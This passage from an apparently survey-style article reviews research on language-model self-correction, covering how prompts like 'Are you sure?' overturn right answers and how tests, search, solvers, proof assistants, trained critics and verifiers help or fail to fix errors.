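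The threshold also fails in the cases where it is needed, when ρ is 1 or more. There κ* is zero or negative, so any word with a positive effect would pass, and the paper calls the threshold vacuous. The paper's check of "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no blind spot. The proof derives that κ must be below κ* but concludes that it must be above.

The argument also does not explain Tsui's result. Tsui inserted both errors as text, and the same network processes both, but under the theory only the internal error is a disturbance that can grow.

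Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ above 1.2 for two ordinary models with blind spots of 61–64%, and about 0.8 or less for two reasoning models with blind spots of 7–10%. This fits their prediction, but other differences between reasoning and ordinary models could also explain it.

### Giving up a right answer

A model can also abandon a right answer because the prompt hints at a problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They report accuracy and the share of right answers that each model overturned. Because there are only two options, one can calculate from these figures how often it changed its wrong answers too. The last two columns show the effect of fine-tuning on a handful of examples in which the model keeps a right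 answer:

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed, fine-tuned | Wrong answers changed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 29% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 52% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 68% | 0% | 2% |

Llama changed its right answers almost as often as its wrong ones, so a change was weak evidence that the first answer had been wrong. This pattern is close to a simple model that Liu and colleagues proposed, in which a biased prompt makes a language model change a fixed share of its answers at random.

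Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B by estimating, at each layer, how strongly the model favored the right answer over the wrong one. The prompt "Are you sure?" produced nearly the same pattern across layers as "You are wrong." They also removed parts of the prompt and measured how this changed the probability of the final answer. The revision prompt most often had the greatest influence when a model changed a right answer, while the original question tended to matter more when the model kept it.

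This suggested repeating the question after the revision prompt as a simple remedy. Doing so cut the share of right answers overturned from 34.0% to 23.1% for GPT-3.5, but only from 58.8% to 52.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning worked better by that measure, but GPT-3.5 and Llama then also almost stopped correcting their wrong answers. Only GPT-4o kept most of its corrections. The other two seem to have learned to keep their first answer rather than to tell right answers from wrong ones.

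### Small models that see the answer

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested whether small models can learn from their mistakes when shown the correct answer. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered arithmetic and logic questions. For each wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, then wrote itself a hint that was not allowed to reveal the answer. It then tried again with only the question and the hint.

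Average accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. For a model that starts at 60%, this means fixing 11% of its errors. The study did not compare this with a second attempt without a hint, so some of even this small gain may be due to chance. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or included irrelevant statements.

The researchers argue that a model that fails with access to the answer will also fail without it. That is plausible, but the model no longer has the answer when it makes its second attempt, so it may have failed to find its error, to describe it in a hint, or to use the hint. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested more directly whether models can find errors, and they had trouble doing so in incorrect math solutions even when given the reference solution.

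### What would separate the explanations?

Many of models' own errors probably come from a lack of knowledge. Presenting these errors as the user's helped models correct only a few of them, and PaLM 2 failed to correct most of its errors even when told where they were. Who appears to have made a claim clearly affects whether a model challenges it, but the evidence that this limits ordinary self-correction is weaker. Suggestive prompts best explain why models abandon right answers, since how often they do so changes with the prompt.

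Training data may contribute to all of these failures. *Confidence v.s. Critique* found that changing the format of fine-tuning data improved models' ability both to keep right answers and to fix wrong ones. But this improvement does not show which step of revision had been failing.

A better experiment would use a model's own right and wrong answers and vary three things independently: who appears to have written the answer, whether the prompt asks for a review, and whether the prompt gives the true location of the error. Researchers would score error detection, error location and the final answer separately. They would also have the model solve each problem from scratch several times to see whether it has the necessary knowledge.

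If models miss errors because of who appears to have written the answer, changing the apparent author should improve final answers even when every prompt asks for a review. If models stop too early, asking for a review should remove most of the difference. If they have trouble locating errors, giving them the true location should help much more than giving them a random one on problems they can solve from scratch. And if they are only following a hint in the prompt, a more suggestive prompt should make them change right answers about as often as wrong ones.

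## How do tools, search and trained critics correct an answer?

A model that reviews its own answer has only the question and the answer to work with. External feedback adds information, such as a sign that the answer is wrong, the location of the error, or a fact the model never learned. The main sources differ in what they receive and return:

| Source | Receives | Returns | What the refiner does |
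|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | A program | Passes, failures, error messages | Changes the faulty code |
| Search engine | Questions about the answer | Passages from web pages | Edits claims that the passages contradict |
| Logic solver | Formulas | A result or an error message | Rewrites formulas the solver can't process |
| Proof assistant | A formal proof | Acceptance, or an error and its position | Writes a new proof |
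| Trained critic | The question and the answer | A comment | Rewrites the answer |

The experiments below date from 2022 and 2023. They are more useful for showing what each kind of feedback contributes than for predicting the scores of current models.

### Running the program

Suppose a model has to write a Python function that finds the median of a list, which is the middle value after sorting, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Its first attempt forgets to sort:

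```python
def median(numbers):
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

A test checks that `median([3, 1, 2])` returns 2, but the function returns 1. The software sends the code back to the model with the message "returned 1, expected 2". The list was out of order, so the model replaces `numbers[...]` with `sorted(numbers)[...]`, and the test passes. The function is still wrong for lists of even length, since `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` returns 3 instead of 2.5, but no test covers that case.

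Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, built this loop using prompts alone. The model can also explain its code line by line before it revises. The loop stops when the feedback indicates that the program is correct, or after ten rounds, though most successful repairs took no more than three. The researchers tested it on TransCoder, where the model translates C++ functions into Python, and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. These are the percentages of correct programs:

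| Task and model | First program | Revised with explanation only | Revised with explanation and test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 90.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

Without running the tests, the models gained at most 3.5 points. With test results, they gained between 3.6 and 13.1.

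Part of the gain comes just from learning which programs are wrong. When the feedback on TransCoder gave no details of the failure, Codex still gained 8.9 points, compared to 12.1 with full feedback. GPT-4 gained only 3.6 points without the details and 13.1 with full feedback, so it relied on the details much more than Codex did.

The TransCoder scores need careful interpretation because the same tests guide the revision and decide the score. The system revises only programs that fail these tests, so revision can't lower accuracy. This resembles an experiment with oracle labels, but a programmer with a test suite can do the same in practice. On MBPP, the model sees only one of the three tests, so a program that passes it can still count as wrong.

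The database queries had no tests, so the model ran its query, looked at the first rows of the result and explained what the query did. One task was to find customers who had both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query accepted customers with either status. The second required a single order to have both statuses and returned nothing. The third correctly selected customers with at least one order of each kind. On Spider, a benchmark of such questions, Codex's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.1%, but GPT-4's rose only from 73.2% to 73.6%. For Codex, debugging one query was as accurate as a vote among 16 queries, although each round of debugging takes several calls to the model.

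### Notes for the next attempt

An error message describes one failure, and a model may repeat the mistake on its next try. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a short note after each failure about what went wrong and what to do differently. The prompt for the next attempt includes up to three of these notes.

In one simulated household task, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried to turn on a lamp that wasn't there. It then noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded. The system, which used GPT-3, eventually completed 130 of 134 such tasks, about 22 percentage points more than a system that started again without notes. A simple rule triggered a new attempt when the model had repeated an action without effect or had taken more than 30 steps.

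For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests and runs its code against them. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, and it solved six of 40 hard LeetCode problems, up from three. On MBPP, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because too many faulty programs passed the model's tests. Only part of this feedback is external, since the interpreter runs the code but the model writes the tests that define correct behavior.

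Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the notes separately, using GPT-4 on 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust:

| Tests | Notes | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the model kept changing programs that already worked and broke them. Tests alone didn't help, which suggests that GPT-4 needed to diagnose a failure before changing the code. But each difference is only four problems and could be chance. The method's benefit also depends on the model, since a weaker open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. The paper's gains on HotpotQA are less informative because the system used the known answers to decide when to retry.

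Coding agents use the same basic loop. They edit files in a software project, run its tests, read the output and edit again. They can often use tests that programmers have already written, so they depend less than Reflexion does on the model's own expectations. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found that success at repeated repair depends heavily on the task, even for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

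### Looking up the facts

Factual text has no test suite, so a system that checks it must first decide what to look up. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used Google's PaLM model for this:

1. The model writes questions that cover the claims in the text.
2. A search engine finds five web pages for each question, and a ranking model selects the most relevant passage.
3. The model compares the answer implied by the text with the answer in the passage.
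4. If the two disagree, the model edits the text to match the passage and changes as little else as possible.

In an example from the prompts, the text claims that a sleeper's nostrils switch every 45 minutes. A search for "How often do your nostrils switch?" finds an article giving a figure of about two hours. The model changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest unchanged.

Chain-of-Verification also turns claims into questions, but it answers them from the model's memory. The wording of the questions matters for search too. For example, one text claimed that California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search for that sentence returned an article making the same claim, but a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that listed South Carolina first.

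The comparison in step 3 prevents needless edits. One text claimed that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. A retrieved passage described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general. Without the comparison, the model changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water", although the passage did not contradict the original claim.

Gao and colleagues measured how many sentences the retrieved passages fully supported, and whether the edited text kept its meaning. For PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% and preserved the meaning of 90% of the texts. An older editing system, EFEC, raised support further, to 48.3%, but preserved the meaning of only 16%. It often lost the meaning by cutting a text down to one sentence. The researchers note that EFEC was trained on single sentences,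 so it was poorly suited to longer texts.

More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits. The system tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these are false, and others, such as "Video games require electricity", are too obvious for most web pages to mention. Even a fully supported sentence can be false, because the source may be wrong.

Small edits can leave a text inconsistent. In one example, a model wrote that the cartoon character Homer Simpson has five fingers per hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. Such inconsistencies may help explain why RARR's edits improved accuracy by about five points on short factual answers but slightly lowered it on questions that required several reasoning steps. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*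 (2025) still used RARR for comparison.

### What the outside information contributes

A system that combines search with self-criticism may improve an answer through either one. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) separated their effects in *CRITIC* by removing the tool but keeping the critique. In the full system, the model drafts an answer, uses a tool to check it, writes a critique based on the result and revises. For factual questions, the tool is Google Search, and the model can revise up to three times. For math problems, the model writes a program, and a Python interpreter returns its result or an error message.

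The table shows accuracy averaged over three sets of factual questions and three sets of math problems. The models are two versions of GPT-3.5 from early 2023:

| Model and task | First answer | Critique without tool | Critique with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, factual questions | 52.5% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Text-davinci-003, factual questions | 48.4% | 48.1% | 53.8% |
| ChatGPT, math | 76.5% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
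| Text-davinci-003, math | 72.9% | 78.0% | 80.2% |

Almost all of the improvement on factual questions depended on search, but most of the improvement on math problems remained without the interpreter. The researchers conclude from the experiment that external feedback is crucial, but the math averages support this only weakly.

The difference makes sense given what the tools return. A search result can contain a fact that the model doesn't know. An interpreter returns the value a program computes, but if the program is based on a misreading of the question, as in the gift-bag problem, it still runs and returns a plausible number.

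The math averages also combine very different results. Without the interpreter, ChatGPT gained 12 points on TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, and nothing on SVAMP, a set of short word problems. The 12-point gain came with no new information, so it may mean that the first prompt was weak.

The version of CRITIC without search is not a strong example of self-correction, because its prompt still expected search evidence and the model had to invent it. A prompt designed for use without tools might have done better. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of how much CRITIC depends on search than of the limits of self-correction.

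### Could the model have searched first?

When a model uses search to revise an answer, any improvement may not be due to the revision itself, because the model could have searched before it first answered. Kamoi and colleagues classify RARR as an unfair test of correction for this reason. They classify CRITIC as fair, but this is better justified for its use of a code interpreter than for its use of search.

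Gou and colleagues do provide some evidence on this point, because they also tested ReAct, a method that searches while it works out its first answer. These are ChatGPT's percentages of exactly matching answers:

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer, no search | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Search during the first answer (ReAct) | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| ReAct, then CRITIC | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |
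| Answer without search, then CRITIC | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

Revision improved the ReAct answers on two of the three datasets, even though ReAct had already used the same search tool. This is a fairer test than comparing CRITIC with an answer from memory. However, ReAct did worse on TriviaQA than answering without search, so its first answers were not the best possible. A better search method might have left less for the revision to fix.

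The objection does not apply to feedback from running code, because the program has to exist first. The developer can still provide the tests beforehand. In Chen and colleagues' TransCoder experiment, the first prompt contained all ten tests for the function, so the only new information during revision was how the model's program behaved on them.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Logic solvers can provide similar feedback. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the language model translates a word problem into formulas, and a solver works out what follows from them. If the solver can't process a formula, it returns an error message, and the model tries again.

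One faulty formula from GPT-4 was "Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9", meaning Subway has rating y and y is greater than 9. The formula does not specify whether this holds for some y or every y, so it is not a complete statement. A valid version is "∃y (Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9)", meaning Subway has some rating y above 9.

On FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems written by experts, GPT-4 scored 70.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 78.9% with the solver, before any error-guided revision. Revision increased the share of problems that the solver could process from 79.9% to 85.8%. Accuracy on the problems it could process barely changed, going from 80.4% to 79.9%.

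These figures imply that revision let the solver process about 12 more problems, of which it got about nine right. Without revision, the system would have fallen back on step-by-step reasoning for those problems and probably solved about as many. The solver was clearly useful, but using its error messages to correct GPT-4's formulas added little. GPT-3.5 had more invalid formulas to repair, and its accuracy on the problems the solver could process rose from 61.8% to 64.3%.

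The benefit is limited because the solver's messages can flag an incomplete formula but not a valid one that misstates the problem. In another example, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote "Dan > Eve". The formula was valid, so the solver derived its answer from a wrong premise.

A proof assistant gives stronger feedback because it checks every step of a formal proof. If the theorem is stated correctly, a proof that the assistant accepts establishes it. *Baldur* (First et al., 2023) used the proof assistant Isabelle to check proofs written by Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. It fine-tuned one version of Minerva to write proofs and another to repair them. It trained the repair model on failed proofs, Isabelle's error messages and correct proofs written by people.

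One theorem concerned sums over a set that could be finite or infinite. The model tried induction, which proves a starting case and then shows how each case leads to the next. Isabelle returned the error "Unable to figure out induct rule" with the line number. The message shows that the choice of rule is the problem. A correct proof names a special rule that covers both kinds of set.

With 16 attempts per theorem, the version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters proved 34.8% of 6,336 theorems. When half of those attempts were repairs that used the failed proof and its error message, it proved 36.3%, or about 95 more theorems. A repair model trained without the error messages did no better than new attempts using the same amount of computation. This is unusually clear evidence for the value of external feedback, because the experiment controls for computation and tests the effect of removing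 only the error message.

Further repairs can also help slightly. One proof followed by two repairs succeeded on 26.2% of the theorems, compared with 25.4% for three independent proofs. A repair can't replace a correct proof with a wrong one, because Isabelle checks every proof and the process stops once it accepts one. The 2025 Olympiad systems described earlier had no such guarantee. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so the verifier was a language model and could make mistakes.

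### Critics trained for the job

For the many tasks that have no tests or formal rules, developers can train a separate model to find errors. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) created the training examples automatically by changing a number or an operator in correct equations for math problems and recording the change. A small model learned to identify the error from the problem and the faulty equation.

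In the pencil problem, they might change 14 × 12 − 50 to 14 + 12 − 50. The critic would learn to respond that the operator in the first step is incorrect. This feedback identifies the error and its location without giving the answer. Models often lack such help when they review their own work.

The researchers then used the critic with GPT-3.5, whose parameters stayed fixed. After one round of feedback, accuracy on SVAMP rose from 67.1% to 70.6%, which cut the number of errors by about a tenth. On a set of artificial logic problems, the gain was 6.8 points. The critic relies on its training on known errors and doesn't look anything up when it reads a new answer, so it will probably be less useful for mistakes unlike those in its training examples.

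A critic can also make a true remark that doesn't help the refiner. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, therefore trained a critic on the results of its advice. It first learned to imitate example critiques. After that, training repeated the following steps:

1. The critic reads a task and a flawed answer, and writes a comment.
2. GPT-3, which stays fixed, revises the answer using the comment.
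3. Software compares the revision with a reference answer and calculates a reward.
4. Training changes the critic to make comments with high rewards more likely.

For planning and summarization, the reward is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words, word pairs and longer sequences the revision shares with the reference. The reference is needed only for training. In one planning example, a plan for putting soap in a dishwasher leaves out a step, and a useful comment is that the dispenser must be opened before soap can be put in it.

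RL4F raised text similarity scores by up to 10% over other ways of producing critiques. The gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 50 to 55. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a good plan may use different words from the reference. Akyürek and colleagues chose GPT-3 partly because earlier work had found that models with fewer than about 50 billion parameters could not make good use of written criticism. A well-trained critic therefore still needs a capable refiner.

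Tests of trained critics can also be unfair, because developers who have enough examples to train a critic could use them to fine-tune the model that writes the first answer. Where they can't change that model, as with GPT-3.5 in the REFINER experiment, they could still put some of the examples in its prompt. A fair test of the critic has to let the first model use the examples too.

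## How far can external feedback be relied on?

External feedback can fail because it is wrong or incomplete, because the model doesn't act on it, or because a successful correction takes more compute than a fresh attempt. In tests from 2026, the strongest models acted on exact feedback almost every time, at least on simple text tasks. For those models, the main concerns are therefore gaps in the feedback and the compute it takes to use it.

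### Tests that pass wrong programs

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, like the median function in the earlier example. The repair loop then stops, and the error reaches the user.

More attempts don't solve this. Suppose a model writes a correct program 70% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 programs, 76 pass, and 70 of those (92%) are correct. If the model keeps writing new programs until one passes, the chance that the accepted program is correct stays at 92%, however many attempts it makes. On a harder task, where only 10% of its programs are correct, 28 in 100 pass and just 36% of those are correct. In general, if p is the chance that a program is correct and β is the share of wrong programs that pass, the accuracy of accepted programs is

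p/(p + (1 − p)β)

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) cites a similar result by Stroebl and colleagues, who showed that a verifier's false positives limit what resampling can achieve.

### What a cheap verifier misses

Rajput and colleagues measured β for language models that act as verifiers in cascades. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question, a verifier judges the answers, and a more expensive model replaces the rejected ones. The researchers gave the verifier each problem and solution but not the known answer, which they used only for scoring.

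When GPT-4o mini checked Qwen 2.5 models' answers on GSM8K, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rate was about the same for the three largest models. The researchers attribute the increase to stronger models making subtler errors. Stronger models also make fewer errors, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through overall.

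A better verifier catches more wrong answers. On hard MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was wrong 39% of the time. GPT-4o mini, used as the verifier, accepted 42% of those wrong answers, so about 16% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. GPT-4.1 accepted about 5% of the wrong answers, which reduced that share to about 2%.

The verifier, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier cancels the cascade's savings, since the system pays for the expensive model on nearly half the questions. But even a perfect verifier would have rejected the 39% of answers that were wrong. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected about 15% of the right answers, so most of the replacements were needed because the first model was weak.

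Monitoring such a system through its own verifier does not reveal the errors the verifier misses. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of its rejected answers. Measured by the verifier, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The fine-tuning, which isn't part of post-hoc correction, damaged the model, but the true rate was about 13% even without it. This was a single training run, so another run may not decline in the same way. Detecting such a gap requires checking a sample of answers independently of the verifier.

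### An error formula for gated correction

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, published in July, measured detection and repair separately. Their software extracts claims from a model's answer, such as the molecular formula of a drug, and compares them with databases. If a claim conflicts with the database, the software sends the model the reference value and the model answers again. The researchers call this gated correction because only flagged claims lead to a revision. Its effect depends on five rates:

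- e₀ is the share of claims that are wrong before correction.
- r_d is the detection recall, the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags.
- r_p is the repair success, the share of flagged wrong claims that the revision makes right.
- φ (phi) is the false-positive rate, the share of right claims that the verifier flags.
- ρ (rho) is the share of wrongly flagged claims that the revision makes wrong.

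A wrong claim becomes right only if the verifier flags it and the model repairs it, which happens with probability r_d·r_p. The wrong claims that remain are therefore e₀(1 − r_d·r_p) of the total. A right claim becomes wrong only if the verifier flags it and the revision breaks it, which adds (1 − e₀)φρ. The error rate after correction is the sum:

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d·r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ

This is the earlier accounting identity, with the correction rate c written as the product r_d·r_p and the corruption rate γ as the product φρ. It applies to claims that the software could read and grade both before and after correction.

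For molecular formulas, the initial error rate e₀ was 22%, the detection rate r_d was 82% and the repair rate r_p was 97%. Of 1,000 claims, 220 would be wrong at first. The verifier would flag about 180 of them and the model would repair about 175, leaving 45 errors, or 4.5%. The observed rate was about 4%. This calculation ignores correct claims that revision makes wrong. If the verifier also flagged 10% of the 780 correct claims and revision made 5% of the flagged ones wrong, there would be about four more errors.

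The formula also shows why Polat and colleagues call detection the bottleneck. In this example, perfect repair would lower the error rate from 4.5% to only 4.0%, while perfect detection would lower it to 0.7%. Across the types of claim they studied, repair success ranged from 80% to 97% and detection recall from 19% to 94%. Recall was lowest for formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), where the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

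Repair was easy because the feedback contained the right answer. Another check flagged formation energies when repeated samples from the model disagreed. This raised recall from 19% to about 95% but did not improve accuracy. The flag marked an answer as unreliable without supplying the correct value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after revision. The check also flagged most of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values.

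The benefit also depended on the model. The error rate for molecular formulas fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started at 10% and 1%, and neither changed significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong but didn't improve, because it wrote them with subscript characters that the software couldn't read.

An authoritative database can also give wrong feedback. One study compared language models' answers about materials' band gaps, the energy an electron needs before it can conduct electricity, with a database of computed values. Computed band gaps are typically 1–2 electronvolts too low, and the models usually gave experimental values instead. A simple comparison flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. Accepting either kind of value reduced the error rate from 34.6% to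 zero.

Feedback on part of an answer may not improve the whole. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. Final accuracy was 83% without correction and 80% when the verifier checked only the underlying facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose to 90% when the verifier also calculated the final quantity and supplied it if the model's answer differed.

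### Correct feedback, wrong answer

Even when feedback is correct, the next answer may still be wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The software masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. Models retried only the problems they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall.

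Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15–25% below the estimated score of a model that made full use of the feedback. On GPQA, the gap was 3–8%. Detailed feedback helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer as wrong.

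To find out why errors remained, the researchers used o4-mini to classify the two Claude versions' failures on four datasets. It labelled 63% to 100% of them "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude did not use it correctly. It attributed at most 31% to poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

"Resistance" may be too strong a term for some of these failures, since a model may understand a correction but be unable to carry it out. For example, no model scored above 20% on a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that models fail to use feedback, because they often returned to one or two options they had already been told were wrong. A model that never repeated a rejected option would get every four-option question right by the fourth attempt.

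Software can prevent some of this repetition. When the researchers drew 25 answers at a higher temperature and discarded those the model had already tried, the two Llama 4 models improved but still fell short of the target. Neither the model's confidence nor its likely familiarity with the subject explained the failures, and different models kept failing on different questions.

### Exact feedback for 19 models

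GPT-4.1 mini could still give poor advice, so a different group removed that uncertainty by using a program to write the feedback. In September 2026, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested 19 models on three kinds of constraint, with 480 cases of each:

- Exact-length tasks require a certain number of words and the presence of a few given words or phrases.
- Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes in particular positions or at the ends of sentences.
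- Compositional tasks require a certain number of sentences and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence.

After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For an exact-length task, it might report that the text has 112 words, the target is 100, and the model must remove 12. The model could revise up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a draft met every constraint:

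| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
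| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The strongest models nearly solved these tasks, and for exact length they did so by revising their drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 5% of first drafts, but on 32% after one revision, 84% after three and 99.6% after eight. The researchers conclude that exact feedback does not make revision reliable, which fits most of the 19 models but not GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

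Size alone does not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. The gap came mainly from how the models revised, rather than from the quality of their first drafts. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having different models revise the same drafts in 240 exact-length cases. With Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama did even better with the other models' drafts, succeeding in 81% to 85% of cases.

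Tests of single edits show what went wrong. These tests kept a draft fixed and varied the number of words the model had to add or remove. Qwen3 32B tended to add too few words and sometimes removed too many. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20.

The model repeated an earlier draft exactly at least once in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of failed lexical runs and 90% of failed compositional runs. In each group, about half or more of the failed runs ended with three identical drafts. Runs with more repetition by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for the size of the remaining error. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since both may result from the task being hard for the model.

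A model that can see its old drafts may copy them, so the researchers tried deleting the earlier conversation from exact-length runs that had started to repeat. They kept only the task, the current draft and its feedback. The share of runs whose next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points for GLM-4, to 8%. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

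### Repair or a fresh attempt?

Feedback can be accurate and the repair successful, yet a new answer might have been cheaper. Suppose a repair succeeds with probability r and costs b tokens, and a fresh attempt succeeds with probability s and costs a tokens. If these figures stay constant and a reliable verifier checks each result, repair is the better use of tokens when

r/b > s/a

Here s is the chance that the model solves a problem it has already failed once. This chance is usually lower than the model's overall accuracy, because the failures include most of the hard problems.

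*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with independent sampling at equal budgets. For self-repair, the model wrote one or more programs, ran the tests, explained each failure and wrote new versions. For independent sampling, it wrote the same total number of programs, each from scratch. A problem counted as solved if any program passed all the tests.

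Repair worked best when it was spread across many different first attempts. On APPS, a set of programming problems of varying difficulty, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems by writing ten programs and repairing each failure once than by writing 20 independent programs without repair. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 independent programs. More first attempts make it more likely that at least one is close to a working solution. GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from repair on APPS as a whole.

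The model's explanations limited these gains. The error messages were accurate, but GPT-4 had to work out the cause, and 32 of the 80 explanations that the researchers read were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 written by human programmers. When GPT-4 received the human explanations for 40 failed programs, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-3.5 also benefited from better feedback, and beat independent sampling on APPS when GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

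Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with a sound verifier, which accepts a solution exactly when it is correct. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the terms disguised. The feedback versions allowed up to 15 rounds. These are the percentages solved:

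| Task | One answer | Feedback: "wrong" only | Feedback: first error | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from many guesses and a reliable check. This fits the results on three of the tasks, where 25 fresh answers did better than either kind of feedback. Fresh answers can also use fewer tokens, because each feedback prompt repeats the whole history, which grows with every round.

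Blocksworld is an exception. Feedback that named the first error raised GPT-4's score from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% when it generated 25 new answers instead. This advantage disappeared in the disguised version of Blocksworld, so detailed feedback may help only when the model understands the terms in the feedback.

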